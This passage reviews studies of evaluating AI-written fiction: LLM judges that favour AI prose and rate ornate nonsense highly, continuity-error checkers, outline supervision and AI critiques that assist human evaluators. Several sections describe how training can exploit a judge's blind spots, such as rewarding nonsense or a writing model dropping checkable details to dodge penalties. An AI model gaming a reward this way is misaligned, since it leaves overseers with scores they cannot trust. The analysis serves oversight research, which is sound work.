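The experiment with 14 writers and 14 judges has the right structure for this comparison, but its overall averages don't isolate the effect because models judged their own passages in only 14 of the 196 combinations of writer and judge. Even if they had chosen their own passage every time and split evenly on the rest, the AI passages' share without labels would have been 53.6 per cent. The actual share was 54.5 per cent, so any general leaning towards AI prose probably extends beyond each model's own work. That leaning may not be a bias, since people also chose GPT-4's passages slightly more often than Queneau's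 when they saw no labels. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* provides stronger evidence of bias, because its judge systematically preferred AI stories that people rated about the same as human ones.

### Damaging good prose

Besides ignoring irrelevant features, a useful judge has to respond to the quality of the writing. *What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026) tested this by damaging passages from novels by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell. One version of each passage replaced unusual words with common ones, so that "spiteful" became "mean". Other versions had flatter rhythm, less imagery, a more generic voice or simpler sentence structure, and a final version combined all the changes. DeepSeek R1 scored every version out of 10 in five separate runs, and QwQ scored them once.

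| Average points lost | DeepSeek R1 | QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Imagery removed | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Rhythm flattened | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Voice made generic | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Sentence structure simplified | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| All of these together | 5.6 | 3.8 |

Both judges passed the basic test, since every kind of damage lowered the average score. DeepSeek R1's written reasoning often included praise for precise word choice, but simplifying a passage's words lowered its score by less than half a point. Moëll concludes that the judge's stated reasons don't fully match what affects its scores.

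The ranking of the kinds of damage is less certain. Replacing a few adjectives is a much smaller change than rewriting every sentence in a neutral voice, so the scores may partly reflect how much of the text changed. With only five passages, one passage can also dominate an average. Fitzgerald's lost 6.2 points when Moëll simplified its sentence structure, and without that passage the average loss falls from 2.8 to about 1.9. Woolf's passage had a similar effect on the average loss for voice.

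The passages are also famous. When DeepSeek R1 rated a wider set of texts, it named the author or the book in its reasoning for four of the five literary ones. A judge that recognizes a damaged passage might give it credit for the original, which would hide the damage, or mark it down for differing from the original. Moëll also wrote five unfamiliar passages in the styles of well-known authors, and these scored 7.8 on average, compared with 9.3 for the originals. He points out that his imitations were probably worse, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of fame. Good stories that no model has seen would make a better test. The study also had no panel of readers scoring the same damaged versions, which would have improved it.

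### Ornate nonsense

Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich made the opposite change, adding literary effects to plain sentences until they stopped making sense. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report from March 2026, describes the experiment. Heilig began with three short sentences about a man walking down a rainy street and seeing a surveillance camera. He then added words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked OpenAI's models to rate each version's literary quality out of 10. One of the most extreme versions included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum".

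The models consistently rated such near-nonsense above the plain text. Heilig found this effect in models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the newest at the time, even with their reasoning features on. Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower the models' rating of it.

The research had not yet been peer reviewed, and The Star reports no average scores, so the size of the effect is unclear. A low mark for the plain text is not in itself a mistake, because those three sentences have little literary merit. The more telling result is that the scores stayed high after the sentences had lost their meaning.

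Heilig had published details of a similar experiment in August 2025. He later noticed that the models called some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspects that OpenAI had changed the models to recognize those phrases. If so, anyone repeating the test needs new nonsense phrases, because a model can learn to reject the published ones and still be swayed by others.

Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who took no part in the research, told AFP that the nonsense can short-circuit a model's judgment, but he doubted that people are very different. He argued that almost any form of intelligence will have blind spots and biases. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) provides some support for this. It compared ten prize-winning stories of about 500 words with GPT-4o's stories on the same premises. When asked, readers who didn't know which were which recognized the AI stories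 as kitschy even when they liked them better, so their preferences were a poor guide to kitsch.

Those stories made sense, however, and Heilig's extreme sentences barely did. Giving his sentences to a panel of readers would directly test Shevlin's reply. If people shared the weakness, the judge would be a more accurate model of human readers but a worse supervisor, because the people checking its work would miss the same failures.

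### Rare texts and high scores

Benchmarks contain few texts like Heilig's, partly because filters like those in *LitBench* and *Beyond Correctness* remove unpopular or faulty texts. A judge can therefore agree well with readers on a benchmark and still have a weakness that the benchmark doesn't test.

Training looks for whatever scores highest, so it can find such a weakness even if the texts that trigger it are rare. Suppose one story in a thousand from a writing model is ornate nonsense, and the judge gives all such stories full marks. A benchmark of 500 random pairs would contain about one of them, so the judge's measured accuracy would hardly change. Now suppose a developer generates 1,000 stories and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that at least one of them is nonsense is

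1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

and the judge would then rank it at the top or tied for it. With 16 stories, the chance is under 2 per cent. Reinforcement learning can go further than this kind of selection, because rewarding the nonsense makes the model produce more of it.

Shevlin similarly thinks this kind of flaw leaves processes with little human oversight open to exploitation. His example is an academic journal that uses language models to review submissions. A researcher could revise a paper against a similar model until its score rose, much as training would change a model's stories to raise their scores.

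Before they train against a judge, developers can test it only on tricks that someone has thought of, such as nonsense, padding and false bylines. To find other tricks, people need to read the stories that the judge scores highest during training, because a random sample would mostly miss them. *LitBench* did something similar when it showed crowd workers the AI stories that its reward model ranked highest and lowest, and the workers only slightly favoured the highest.

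## Error-detection studies: splitting a novel into checkable properties

Some questions about a novel have answers that don't depend on taste. A character can't be 34 in chapter 2 and 29 a year later, and a detective can't use a clue that nobody has found yet. An evaluator can therefore split part of the judgment into small questions about ages, places, the order of events, who knows what, and the rules of the invented world.

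### How a checker works

Suppose a checker reads a 40-chapter fantasy novel. From chapter 2 it extracts the statement that the bridge at Orn has burned down, and stores it with the chapter number and the original sentence. In chapter 31 a character rides across the same bridge. The checker compares this with its record and reports a possible conflict, quoting both passages. A person reads the two passages and decides whether the author made a mistake.

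The record has to allow for change, since someone may have rebuilt the bridge in chapter 19. *Narrative World Model* (2026) describes a record in which each entry has a source chapter, supporting evidence, a confidence level and the period for which it holds. A search returns the latest state valid at a given chapter.

Characters' beliefs need separate entries. In an example from *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), Leo leaves a key in a drawer, and Mara moves it into a hollow book while he is away. If Leo later looks in the drawer, the story is consistent because he is acting on a false belief, but if he walks straight to the book, the story has an error. In both papers, these records are for models that write stories, but a checker needs the same information.

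In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a checker that scans a story for five categories of error: timeline and plot, characters, world-building, factual details, and narrative style. These cover 19 types of error, from changed eye colour to abandoned plot threads. The checker doesn't keep a permanent record. For each category, it extracts passages that might conflict, compares them in pairs, and reports the contradictions with quotations, positions and reasons.

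### Comparing every chapter with every other

A checker could also compare every pair of chapters directly. A novel of *n* chapters has n(n − 1) / 2 pairs, which is 780 for 40 chapters. Each chapter appears in 39 of those pairs, so the checker processes 39 times as much text as the novel contains.

False reports increase with the number of pairs. If the checker wrongly reports a conflict in 2 per cent of comparisons, it produces about 16 false reports. If the novel has five real contradictions and the checker finds four, only four of its 20 reports are correct. A person who needs three minutes per report can check all 20 in an hour, compared with six hours for reading the book, but the reports won't include the fifth contradiction. With 80 chapters there would be 3,160 pairs and about 63 false reports.

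A record reduces the work to 39 comparisons, one for each chapter after the first. The 2 per cent rate probably wouldn't hold, because each comparison involves many more facts. The checker can also miss a contradiction if it didn't record the earlier fact.

*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) tested how much a model writing a story benefits from a record of the story and from access to the earlier text. The system records characters, past events and promises the story has yet to fulfil, and it can search, reread and correct earlier chapters. In stories of 20,000 words, a judge model reported 8.4 contradictions per 10,000 words. The count rose to 9.4 without the record and to 9.8 without the tools for rereading and correcting. Removing the record mainly led to timeline errors and abandoned plot threads, while removing the tools led to more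 errors of detail. A model checking a story for errors would probably also benefit from having both a record and the original text.

Comparing single sentences works much worse. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, gave every ordered pair of sentences in each short story to a model trained to recognize contradictions. Even a 40-sentence story has 1,560 such pairs. The model flagged every story with an error, but also about 94 per cent of those without one. Sentences often seem to conflict only when read out of context. In one fairy tale, a dragon begins a year-long sleep and soon afterwards chases a prince, which makes sense only to a reader who knows that his brothers woke him in between.

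### Planted errors in short stories

To measure detection, Ahuja and colleagues needed stories with known errors. They took old tales and other short fiction, had a language model divide each story into three acts, and extracted facts from the first act. A model then rewrote the story as if one of those facts were false. They joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts, which produced a contradiction. In one altered Norwegian tale, a household lays out a feast for some trolls, who then look around puzzled because they can't find it.

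At least three people checked each planted error, and 207 of about 300 stories passed. These and 207 unaltered stories form FlawedFictions, a benchmark whose stories average 731 words. A second set has 200 fairy tales averaging 2,703 words. Nine English students judged 50 of the shorter stories, with three students per story.

The table gives the share of flawed stories that each evaluator flagged and the share of unaltered stories that it flagged by mistake (the false-alarm rate). The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision (the share of reports that were correct) and recall (the share of flawed stories detected).

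| | Detected, short stories | False alarms, short stories | Detected, longer stories | False alarms, longer stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English students | 64% | 12% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | 31% | 77% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a second check | 63% | 15% | 49% | 31% |
| o1 | 42% | 2% | 29% | 9% |

The students and Claude each judged 76 per cent of the short stories correctly, but they made different mistakes. The students mostly overlooked details, while Claude and GPT-4o misread what was there, for instance by treating a character's bluff as a contradiction or miscounting the characters still alive. A model that searches for errors and a person who checks its reports might therefore do better together than either would alone. When a second copy of Claude did the checking, it removed half of the false alarms but also many correct reports.

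Claude flagged 77 per cent of the flawed longer stories, but it quoted sentences from both sides of the planted contradiction in only 33 per cent. So in more than half of its correct verdicts, it pointed to the wrong place. A supervisor who counted only the verdicts would have overestimated how well it found the errors. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but even the longer stories are only about 3 per cent of the length of a novel.

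Some of the unaltered stories had errors too. When people reviewed 37 of Claude's supposed false alarms, they accepted eight as real contradictions, and the researchers removed those stories from the benchmark. An experimenter who plants an error knows about that one but may not know about others in the same story.

### Claims about whole novels

Two data sets from 2024 had already used whole books. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) introduced NoCha, a set of 1,001 pairs of claims about recently published novels, written by people who had read them. One claim in each pair is true, and the other differs only in a false detail about the same event or character. A model receives the whole book and one claim at a time, and gets credit for a pair only if it labels both claims correctly.

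This scoring penalizes lucky guesses. A model that always answers "true" labels half the claims correctly but gets no pairs right, and random guessing gets 25 per cent of pairs. A model that is right about 80 per cent of claims, with independent errors, gets 64 per cent of pairs. The readers had already read the books, so nobody had to read a novel just to create the answer key. But the task is easier than checking a manuscript, because someone has already picked out the claim to check.

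*FABLES* (2024) examined summaries of whole books for faithfulness, meaning whether a summary's claims are true of the book, and for omissions. Checking claims one by one can't reveal an omission, since every sentence in a summary of a murder mystery could be true even if none mentioned the murder.

A summary can also create a contradiction. In later experiments by Ahuja and colleagues, Claude with its second check flagged errors in 31 per cent of original fairy tales and in at least 45 per cent of their summaries, whichever model wrote them. One summary left out the dragon's brothers, so the dragon was asleep in one sentence and chasing the prince in the next. Some of the flagged errors were surely false alarms, but the summaries were short, which should have made those less likely. A person who supervises a novel through summaries could therefore blame the writing model for an error that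 the assistant introduced in the summary.

### Consistency in long generated stories

Li and colleagues built ConStory-Bench, a benchmark of 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. To validate their checker, they had a model write 200 separate stories with 1,000 planted errors. The checker found 55 per cent of the errors, and 88 per cent of its reports were correct. If it had an independent 45 per cent chance of missing each error, it would have a 20 per cent chance of missing both contradictions in a story that contained two.

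Two professional writers of web novels found about 14 per cent of the errors on average, according to the paper's table, although its text says 17 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that automated checking is more reliable than human judgment. But the writers finished all 200 stories in two days and were paid a dollar a story. If they worked ten hours a day, they had six minutes to read each story, find its errors, copy out the quotations and explain each conflict. Ahuja's students, who had an estimated 15 minutes for a much shorter text, detected 64 per cent of flawed stories. The comparison with the writers shows that a checker can help people who are short of time, but not that it outperforms a careful editor.

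The planted errors also make the checker's reports look more trustworthy than they would be in ordinary use, because with five errors in every story, most reports are likely to be correct. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*, two people read each of 36 generated stories with no planted errors and looked for the same 19 types. The final human reference contained only five errors in total. The automatic judge found four of them and made four false reports, so only half of its reports were correct.

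The two readers disagreed about questions of fact more than one might expect. They gave the same answer for 98.4 per cent of combinations of story and error type, but nearly all of those answers were "no error", and kappa was only 0.55. Both marked an error in seven cases, and only one did in another eleven. The final count was five errors, fewer than the seven they had agreed on, so even this reference is uncertain.

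Error counts from different studies aren't comparable. Li and colleagues report 0.11 errors per 10,000 words for GPT-5 and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Wan and Chen used prompts from the same benchmark but a different judge and modified instructions. They report 5.4 types of error per 10,000 words for the newer GPT-5.6 Luna when it wrote a story in one go. The newer model is unlikely to be almost fifty times less consistent, so the judge and its instructions probably account for most of the difference.

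A judge can also miss more errors as stories get longer. Up to about 10,000 words, the number of reported errors rises roughly in proportion to the length of the story. When Wan and Chen had a judge read much longer stories, the number of reported errors per 10,000 words fell by about 40 per cent between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and again between 50,000 and 100,000. The total number of reported errors therefore grew only 1.8 times (5 × 0.6 × 0.6) as the stories became five times as long. The rate fell because the judge failed to list all the errors in such long texts, not because the writing had improved. A developer might have concluded that the longest stories were the most consistent.

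Under the revised instructions, the judge reports errors only in roughly the last 10,000 words but checks those words against everything before them. In a separate test with planted contradictions, the judge's detection rate didn't fall even when it had 100,000 words to look back over. It could apparently find an old fact when it had a particular new statement to check, but couldn't list every conflict in a whole book.

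With the new instructions, the error rate in stories that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote from a running summary rose from 9.2 per 10,000 words at the shortest length to 11.8 at the longest. With a structured record, the rate rose from 6.4 to 7.2. These figures cover only the endings, though, and Li and colleagues found that contradictions in their shorter stories clustered around the middle. Checking a whole 100,000-word novel this way would take ten windows. The judge would read 10,000 words for the first, 20,000 for the second and so on, or 550,000 in all, which is still far less than it would read to compare every pair of chapters.

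### Contradictions on purpose

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish deliberate contradictions, such as those that set up a surprise ending, from mistakes. For example, the narrator of a crime novel might claim in chapter 1 that he never met the victim, then describe their last dinner in chapter 20. A checker would be right to report the conflict, but the plot may depend on it.

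Storing the speaker with each statement helps when two characters disagree. It helps less in a first-person novel, where every statement comes from the same narrator. A developer could tell the checker to excuse unreliable narrators, but the checker would then have to recognize them. *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to assume another character will contradict the narrator when nothing in the passage supports this. A checker that makes the same mistake might excuse a real error as deliberate.

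Even an accidental contradiction can depend on what readers assume. Ahuja and colleagues define a continuity error as a statement whose opposite follows from the rest of the story. In *Citizen Kane*, reporters investigate the last word of a man who died alone. This is an error only if we assume that nobody hears a person who dies alone, which the film never states. To decide which assumptions to allow, the researchers use the philosopher David Lewis's proposal that an unstated claim is true in a story if making it false would take the story further from the world readers believe in. London's real geography therefore holds in the Sherlock Holmes stories, but the rule that horses can't talk doesn't hold in a fairy tale with a talking horse. When a model moved such a tale to the present day and none of the characters reacted to the horse, the same scene became an error.

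Two quotations are thus enough to show that statements conflict, but not always that the author made a mistake. To judge that, a person may need to know the genre, the narrator and how the book ends, which reduces the time the checker saves.

### Faults without a location

When an author never resolves a plot thread, a checker can quote the passage that opens it but not a second passage that contradicts it. *Low-Shot Learning for Fictional Claim Verification* (2023) measures this kind of error as the share of the story that is missing. If a story has *n* sentences and needs *m* more to be complete, that share is m / (n + m). The paper describes this as less well defined than a continuity error, since someone has to decide how many sentences the story needs. A checker that keeps a list of plot threads can report which ones are unresolved at the end, but the author may have left some open on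 purpose.

Dullness is even harder to reduce to factual checks. A chapter in which two brothers argue about their inheritance may be good on its own but tedious as the ninth such chapter in a row, and how much repetition is too much depends on the reader. Splitting the evaluation into factual checks therefore fails the requirement that the parts cover everything that matters.

A novel can pass every check and still be bad. For example, 300 pages about a clerk who files the same form each morning would be tedious even if every date were correct and every colleague's eyes stayed the same colour. Vagueness also helps a novel pass, because an author who never mentions a date can't contradict one. If a developer penalised a writing model for each contradiction during training, the model could improve its score by including fewer details that can be checked.

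### How much consistency contributes to the overall verdict

None of these studies measures how much readers' overall verdict depends on consistency. The reader criteria that Yang and Jin collected include plot and world-building, where contradictions matter, but also writing quality and enjoyment.

The closest evidence comes from another test in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*, in which people read 15 generated stories, five from each of three systems, all at least 40,000 words long. The system that received the full text of the story so far scored highest for world and coherence, with 88 out of 100, but lowest overall, with 80.1. The paper's own system scored 86 for coherence and 84.5 overall.

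This is only weak evidence that consistency matters little, because the readers never gave an overall verdict. The researchers calculated the ranking from five scores, giving style and creativity a weight of 6 out of 16 and world and coherence only 2. If all five scores had counted equally, the most coherent system would have come second instead of last. Five stories per system are also too few for a firm conclusion.

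*The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) compared a computed measure of a story's coherence with readers' ratings of coherence. The correlation was 0.16, so the measure accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The paper suggests that readers' ratings also reflect things such as the quality of the writing and the depth of the characters. The measure doesn't count contradictions, so the result doesn't show how much they bother readers. An experimenter could test this by planting contradictions in some copies of a good novel and asking separate groups of readers to rate the two versions.

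## Generation experiments: supervising the outline before the text

Many story-writing systems produce a plan first, which an overseer can check for faults before the model writes the whole book. In hierarchical story generation, a model expands a premise of a few sentences into an outline, the outline into chapter plans and the chapter plans into prose, and then revises the prose. A person could step in after any of these stages.

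Judging outlines would take much less reading than judging novels. A 600-word outline takes about two and a half minutes to read, compared with six hours for a 90,000-word novel. Comparing ten thousand pairs of outlines would therefore take about 800 hours, or five months of full-time work, instead of sixty years for novels. But these comparisons would help only to the extent that a good outline leads to a good book.

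### Re3 and DOC

Researchers were already generating stories from plans in 2018, but most of the results were no longer than a paragraph or two. *Re3* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words. GPT-3 first turns a premise into a setting, up to three characters and a three-point outline, then drafts the story passage by passage, with the relevant parts of the plan and a summary of recent events in its prompt. Two smaller models rank alternative versions of each passage by how well each fits the preceding text and the current outline point. Finally, the system checks for contradictions about the characters and corrects them.

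The successor system, DOC (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2022), uses a more detailed plan. It divides each outline point into smaller events, then divides those again, to produce stories averaging 3,500 words. A separate controller model steers the writing model's word choices towards the current event.

In both evaluations, people compared two texts and marked which was better on each quality, or whether both or neither were good. Crowd workers compared whole stories from Re3 with stories that GPT-3 wrote without a plan. Other annotators then compared passages of 1,000 to 1,500 words from DOC and Re3.

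| Share of texts marked as good | Coherent plot | Faithful to premise or outline | Interesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 without a plan | 45.7% | 44.0% | 45.0% |
| Re3, compared with GPT-3 | 60.0% | 64.0% | 54.3% |
| Re3, compared with DOC | 45.1% | 37.1% | 39.4% |
| DOC | 67.6% | 65.3% | 60.1% |

All the differences were statistically significant except Re3's lead over GPT-3 in interest. Each system's percentages depend on which system it was compared with, so DOC's percentages can't be compared directly with GPT-3's.

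Planning and the ranking of written passages both contributed to Re3's improvement. When Yang and colleagues removed the plan, 46.7 per cent of stories had a coherent plot, compared with 63.3 per cent for the full system. Removing the ranking had almost as large an effect (42.3 per cent, compared with 56.0 per cent for the full system). An overseer who sees only the outline has no part in choosing between passages.

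DOC also includes an experiment in supervising plans. Participants wrote a premise and spent up to 15 minutes editing the plan, but did not edit the story text. With Re3 they edited only a short outline, while with DOC they could also edit two further levels of detail. Over 20 runs, 80 per cent of responses favoured DOC for following the author's intentions and 17 per cent favoured Re3. For quality, 75 per cent favoured DOC and 15 per cent Re3.

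Fifteen minutes of editing apparently helps more when the plan is detailed. But participants edited the plan in both conditions, so the experiment doesn't show how much the editing helped. Their comments on the finished stories ranged from disappointed to pleased.

### Later planning systems

*A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (Song, 2026) describes four later systems that plan in different ways. DOME writes a five-act outline, StoryWriter creates linked events and assigns them to chapters, CogWriter drafts a plan and revises it, and SuperWriter gives each planned paragraph a word count. According to Song, DOME's developers reported 15 to 27 per cent fewer contradictions than with Re3 and DOC.

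The stories have also become longer. *Long Story Generation via Knowledge Graph and Literary Theory* (2025) had people compare its stories of at least 10,000 words with stories from DOC and other systems. One question was whether a story's beginning and end shared a theme, which is hard to judge from the 1,000-word passages used to evaluate DOC.

### A reward from published chapters

Most planning systems rely on hand-written prompts. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, instead trained a model to plan, with a reward derived from published novels. They collected 30 recent novels and set aside four for validation and four for testing.

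For each chapter, the planning model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, receives a sketch of the whole book, a summary of the story so far, notes on the three main characters and the full previous chapter. It also receives a short synopsis of the real next chapter, on average 7.4 per cent of the chapter's length. The model reasons about this material, then writes a more detailed plan. A frozen copy of the same model, the story generator, writes the chapter from the material and the plan.

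The reward doesn't depend on the chapter that the generator writes. It depends on how much the plan helps the generator predict the real one. The measure is perplexity, which for a text of *T* tokens (words or parts of words) with predicted probabilities p₁ to p_T is

PPL = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T).

A perplexity of 20 means that the generator is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. If *x* is the story material, *y* the real chapter and *a* the plan, the percentage improvement is

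I = 100 × (1 − PPL(y | x, a) / PPL(y | x)).

A plan that lowers the perplexity from 20 to 19.7 has an improvement of 1.5%. The reward is 0 for improvements below 0.05%, 0.5 from 0.05% up to 1%, 0.9 from 1% up to 2%, and 1 for anything higher. During training, the model writes 16 plans for each chapter, and the algorithm makes the plans with above-average rewards more likely.

A 1 per cent improvement applies to every token, so over a chapter of 2,500 tokens it makes the exact text about 80 billion times as probable, though still extremely improbable. Before training, the plans made the real chapters slightly harder to predict. On the test books, the trained model's average improvement ranged from 0.6 per cent for historical fiction to 1.7 per cent for science fiction.

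Gurung and Lapata then had people who work in creative writing compare the generated chapters. They drew five chapter positions from each of the four test books and collected one judgment for each pair of chapters. The three alternatives to the trained planner were the generator without a plan, the generator with a plan from the untrained model, and a generator fine-tuned directly on real chapters.

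| Share preferring the trained planner's chapter to one from | Overall | Plot | Characters | Creativity | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator without a plan | 76.5% | 52.9% | 46.7% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| Untrained planner | 64.7% | 62.5% | 61.5% | 70.6% | 58.8% |
| Fine-tuned generator | 90.0% | 89.5% | 89.5% | 84.2% | 88.9% |

The fine-tuned generator often repeated itself, so it was a weak baseline. The comparison with the untrained planner is the best test of the reward, because the two planners differ only in training. The overall result of that comparison corresponds to 11 wins out of 17, presumably excluding ties, and chance would produce at least 11 wins about one time in six. The result against the generator without a plan corresponds to 13 wins out of 17, which is harder to attribute to luck.

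The trained planner improved creativity and language compared with using no plan, but made little difference to plot or characters. This may be because every version of the chapter was generated from a synopsis of the real one, so even the generator without a plan had a rough account of what should happen.

### What predictability leaves out

The reward measures how much a plan helps one model predict the words that one author wrote. Gurung and Lapata assume that plans with higher rewards also lead to better chapters. In 60 comparisons, the improvement in perplexity had a correlation of 0.33 with people's preferences. This gives the assumption some support, but the reward misses much of what readers care about.

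A plan that takes the story in another direction gets no reward unless it helps predict the real chapter, even if the result would have been just as good. A plan might also get a reward just for naming people and objects that are about to appear. The calculation also requires the real next chapter, so it can't score a plan for a new novel.

A plan that anticipates a surprising chapter can greatly improve the prediction, but the thresholds favour cautious plans. Suppose one kind of plan always improves the prediction by 0.5 per cent, which earns a reward of 0.5. Another kind guesses a twist correctly two times in five, which improves the prediction by 5 per cent and earns a reward of 1, and otherwise achieves nothing. Its average improvement is four times as large, at 2 per cent, but its average reward is only 0.4, so training would favour the cautious plan.

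This preference could matter for literary fiction. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) measured how often stories depart from forecasts of what will happen next. Stories from *The New Yorker* scored higher than stories by language models and stories in two other collections, and differences in length didn't explain the gap.

In initial tests, people almost always preferred the published chapter to the model's, so Gurung and Lapata left published chapters out of the main comparisons.

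### Approving a plan or scoring its results

An overseer can approve a plan because it looks good, or have the model carry it out and score the result. This contrast came up in the discussion of OpenAI's book-summarizing model. If a plan is too large and complex for a person to understand, the overseer can only judge it by its result. That requires some measure of success, which the model can learn to exploit during training.

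DOC's participants judged plans by reading them, as did the annotators who compared 100 pairs of outlines for *THOUGHTSCULPT* (2024), a method that repeatedly revises an outline to make it more interesting. The paper's rationale is that a dull outline is unlikely to lead to a captivating draft. Even if this is true, it justifies only rejecting dull outlines, because an interesting outline can still lead to a dull draft.

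Approving an outline takes little effort and happens before the model writes the text. But if the model were trained on this approval, it would learn to write outlines that appeal to reviewers. An outline can describe a quiet friendship slowly turning into betrayal without showing how any scene would make this believable.

Scoring the finished text measures what the overseer wants to know more directly, but someone has to read the whole book. A judge model saves that time but reintroduces the biases of judge models. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) uses such a judge, a reward model that compares written continuations of a story, with adherence to the outline as one of several criteria. Gurung and Lapata avoid a judge by using published chapters, so their reward measures how a plan affects the prediction of those chapters, not the quality of the chapter the plan produces.

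An overseer could also combine the two kinds of supervision by approving most outlines on sight and having people read a few of the resulting novels in full to check whether the approved outlines lead to better books.

### From approved outline to finished text

Approving an outline has little value if the model doesn't follow it. Yang and colleagues asked annotators whether each of the smallest events in DOC's outlines occurred in the corresponding passage or one next to it. They found that 58.5 per cent did, compared with 37.8 per cent when DOC ran without its controller. At the higher rate, a person who approved 40 events would find about 17 of them missing from those passages. Re3 had similar problems. One of its outlines begins with a woman's journey to the 19th century, where she meets a man named Jaxon. The story instead introduces Jaxon as her friend's fiancé and returns to the planned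 plot only later.

These systems used models from 2022 or earlier, and current models probably follow outlines more closely. Turning up DOC's controller to enforce the outline more strongly also made the prose narrower and more repetitive. But drift from the outline is relatively easy to supervise, because a person can check whether a passage contains a particular event without reading the rest of the book.

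Yang and colleagues observed that errors in DOC's detailed outlines were especially damaging because they led to further errors in the draft. Correcting one error in the outline may therefore prevent several in the text, which is a good reason to review plans early.

One story can be much better than another that follows the same outline. *Narrative Keyframing for Generative Creative Writing* (2026) expanded the same outlines with ordinary prompting and with a system that first writes about the events from each character's perspective. Three raters with creative-writing experience compared the stories without knowing which system had written them. They generally preferred the character-based versions. When they preferred the ordinary ones, they mentioned "cleaner sentence structure" and better pacing. An overseer who saw only the outline would have had to score both versions the same.

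Some qualities of a story exist only in its sentences. The rubric for long stories used in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* penalizes weak dialogue, purple prose and forced metaphors, none of which an outline would reveal. It also penalizes character transformations that the story hasn't prepared for. An outline contains the transformation, but usually not the scenes needed to make it believable.

*From Personas to Plot* (2026) illustrates that better structure can come with weaker prose. It compares MAGNET, a system of several agents built around the characters, with StoryWriter and other systems by counting the faults marked in an edit of each story. In 20-page stories, MAGNET had fewer story-level faults than StoryWriter (16.5 against 29.4) but more sentence-level faults (19.3 against 12.3). MAGNET's structural advantage is uncertain, however, because in the paper's rubric scores for 100-page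 stories, it received 80.0 at the story level, while another system, StoryBox, received 86.2.

A detailed plan may still improve the prose indirectly. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) uses a reward model to score prose that language models wrote with and without detailed content in the prompt. It concludes that models can't reliably write at the level of a trained or award-winning author, especially when they aren't given original content. The paper suggests that detailed content helps because it leaves the model less to invent.

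### How well outline scores predict scores of the text

Song measured this directly by separately scoring the outlines and finished texts from seven writing methods. The correlation between overall outline and text scores was 0.43, and correlations between related qualities, such as outline consistency and text coherence, ranged from 0.45 to 0.58. But outlines that were more faithful to their source tended to go with texts that scored lower for empathy (−0.32), surprise (−0.28) and creativity (−0.21).

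In this experiment, unlike in ordinary story generation, each method extracted an outline from an existing text and then expanded it again. The outline's score depended heavily on how well it matched the original, so a high score didn't necessarily mean that the outline was promising. The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote and judged all the texts, and the finished texts came from only six source texts.

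The published scores don't support a precise figure either. CogWriter's outlines rank second of the seven methods in one table and last in another. On one of the two overall measures of the finished texts, the methods' text rankings have a correlation of −0.29 with their outline rankings in the first table and 0.57 with those in the second. With only seven methods, neither correlation is reliable.

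If the correlation really were about 0.45, outline supervision would still be worthwhile because outlines are quick to read. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, choosing the best of 16 outlines would raise the novel's expected quality by about 0.8 standard deviations (0.45 × 1.77) and take less than 40 minutes of reading. Reading three complete novels and keeping the best would raise it by about 0.85 but take 18 hours.

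This calculation assumes that the correlation also holds for the outlines people like most. Training the model to win approval for its outlines could weaken the correlation through over-optimization.

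## Assistance experiments: AI-written critiques for human evaluators

An evaluator who reads the finished text can still get help judging it. In the simplest arrangement, a language model writes a critique, and the evaluator checks each reported fault against the text before giving a verdict. Developers can also use critiques to train a reward model, but in these experiments a person reads them first.

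The method works if checking a fault is easier than finding it. Suppose a reader notices 30 per cent of a story's continuity errors by herself. The critic lists half of all the errors, and she accepts nine in ten of its correct reports. If the two overlook errors independently, the share she ends up with is

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.615.

The evaluator's detection rate has doubled, but the AI critic will also report faults that aren't there, and she has to reject those. If she accepts everything it reports, the critic is in effect deciding the verdict.

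### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tested the method on summaries of short stories, encyclopedia entries and web articles. The passages were about 1,500 to 2,900 words long, and each summary covered one aspect, such as a story's setting. Paid labelers wrote down every fault they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

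Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading. Their writers recorded the flaw they had planted, then checked whether the labelers found it and whether the labelers' other criticisms were valid. The last row of the table is calculated from the two rows above it.

| Misleading summaries | Labelers alone | Labelers with critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
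| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid criticisms per summary | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The 18-point gain is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But labelers still missed more than half of the planted flaws and saved no time. They also submitted more invalid criticisms, because the total number of criticisms grew while the share that were invalid stayed the same.

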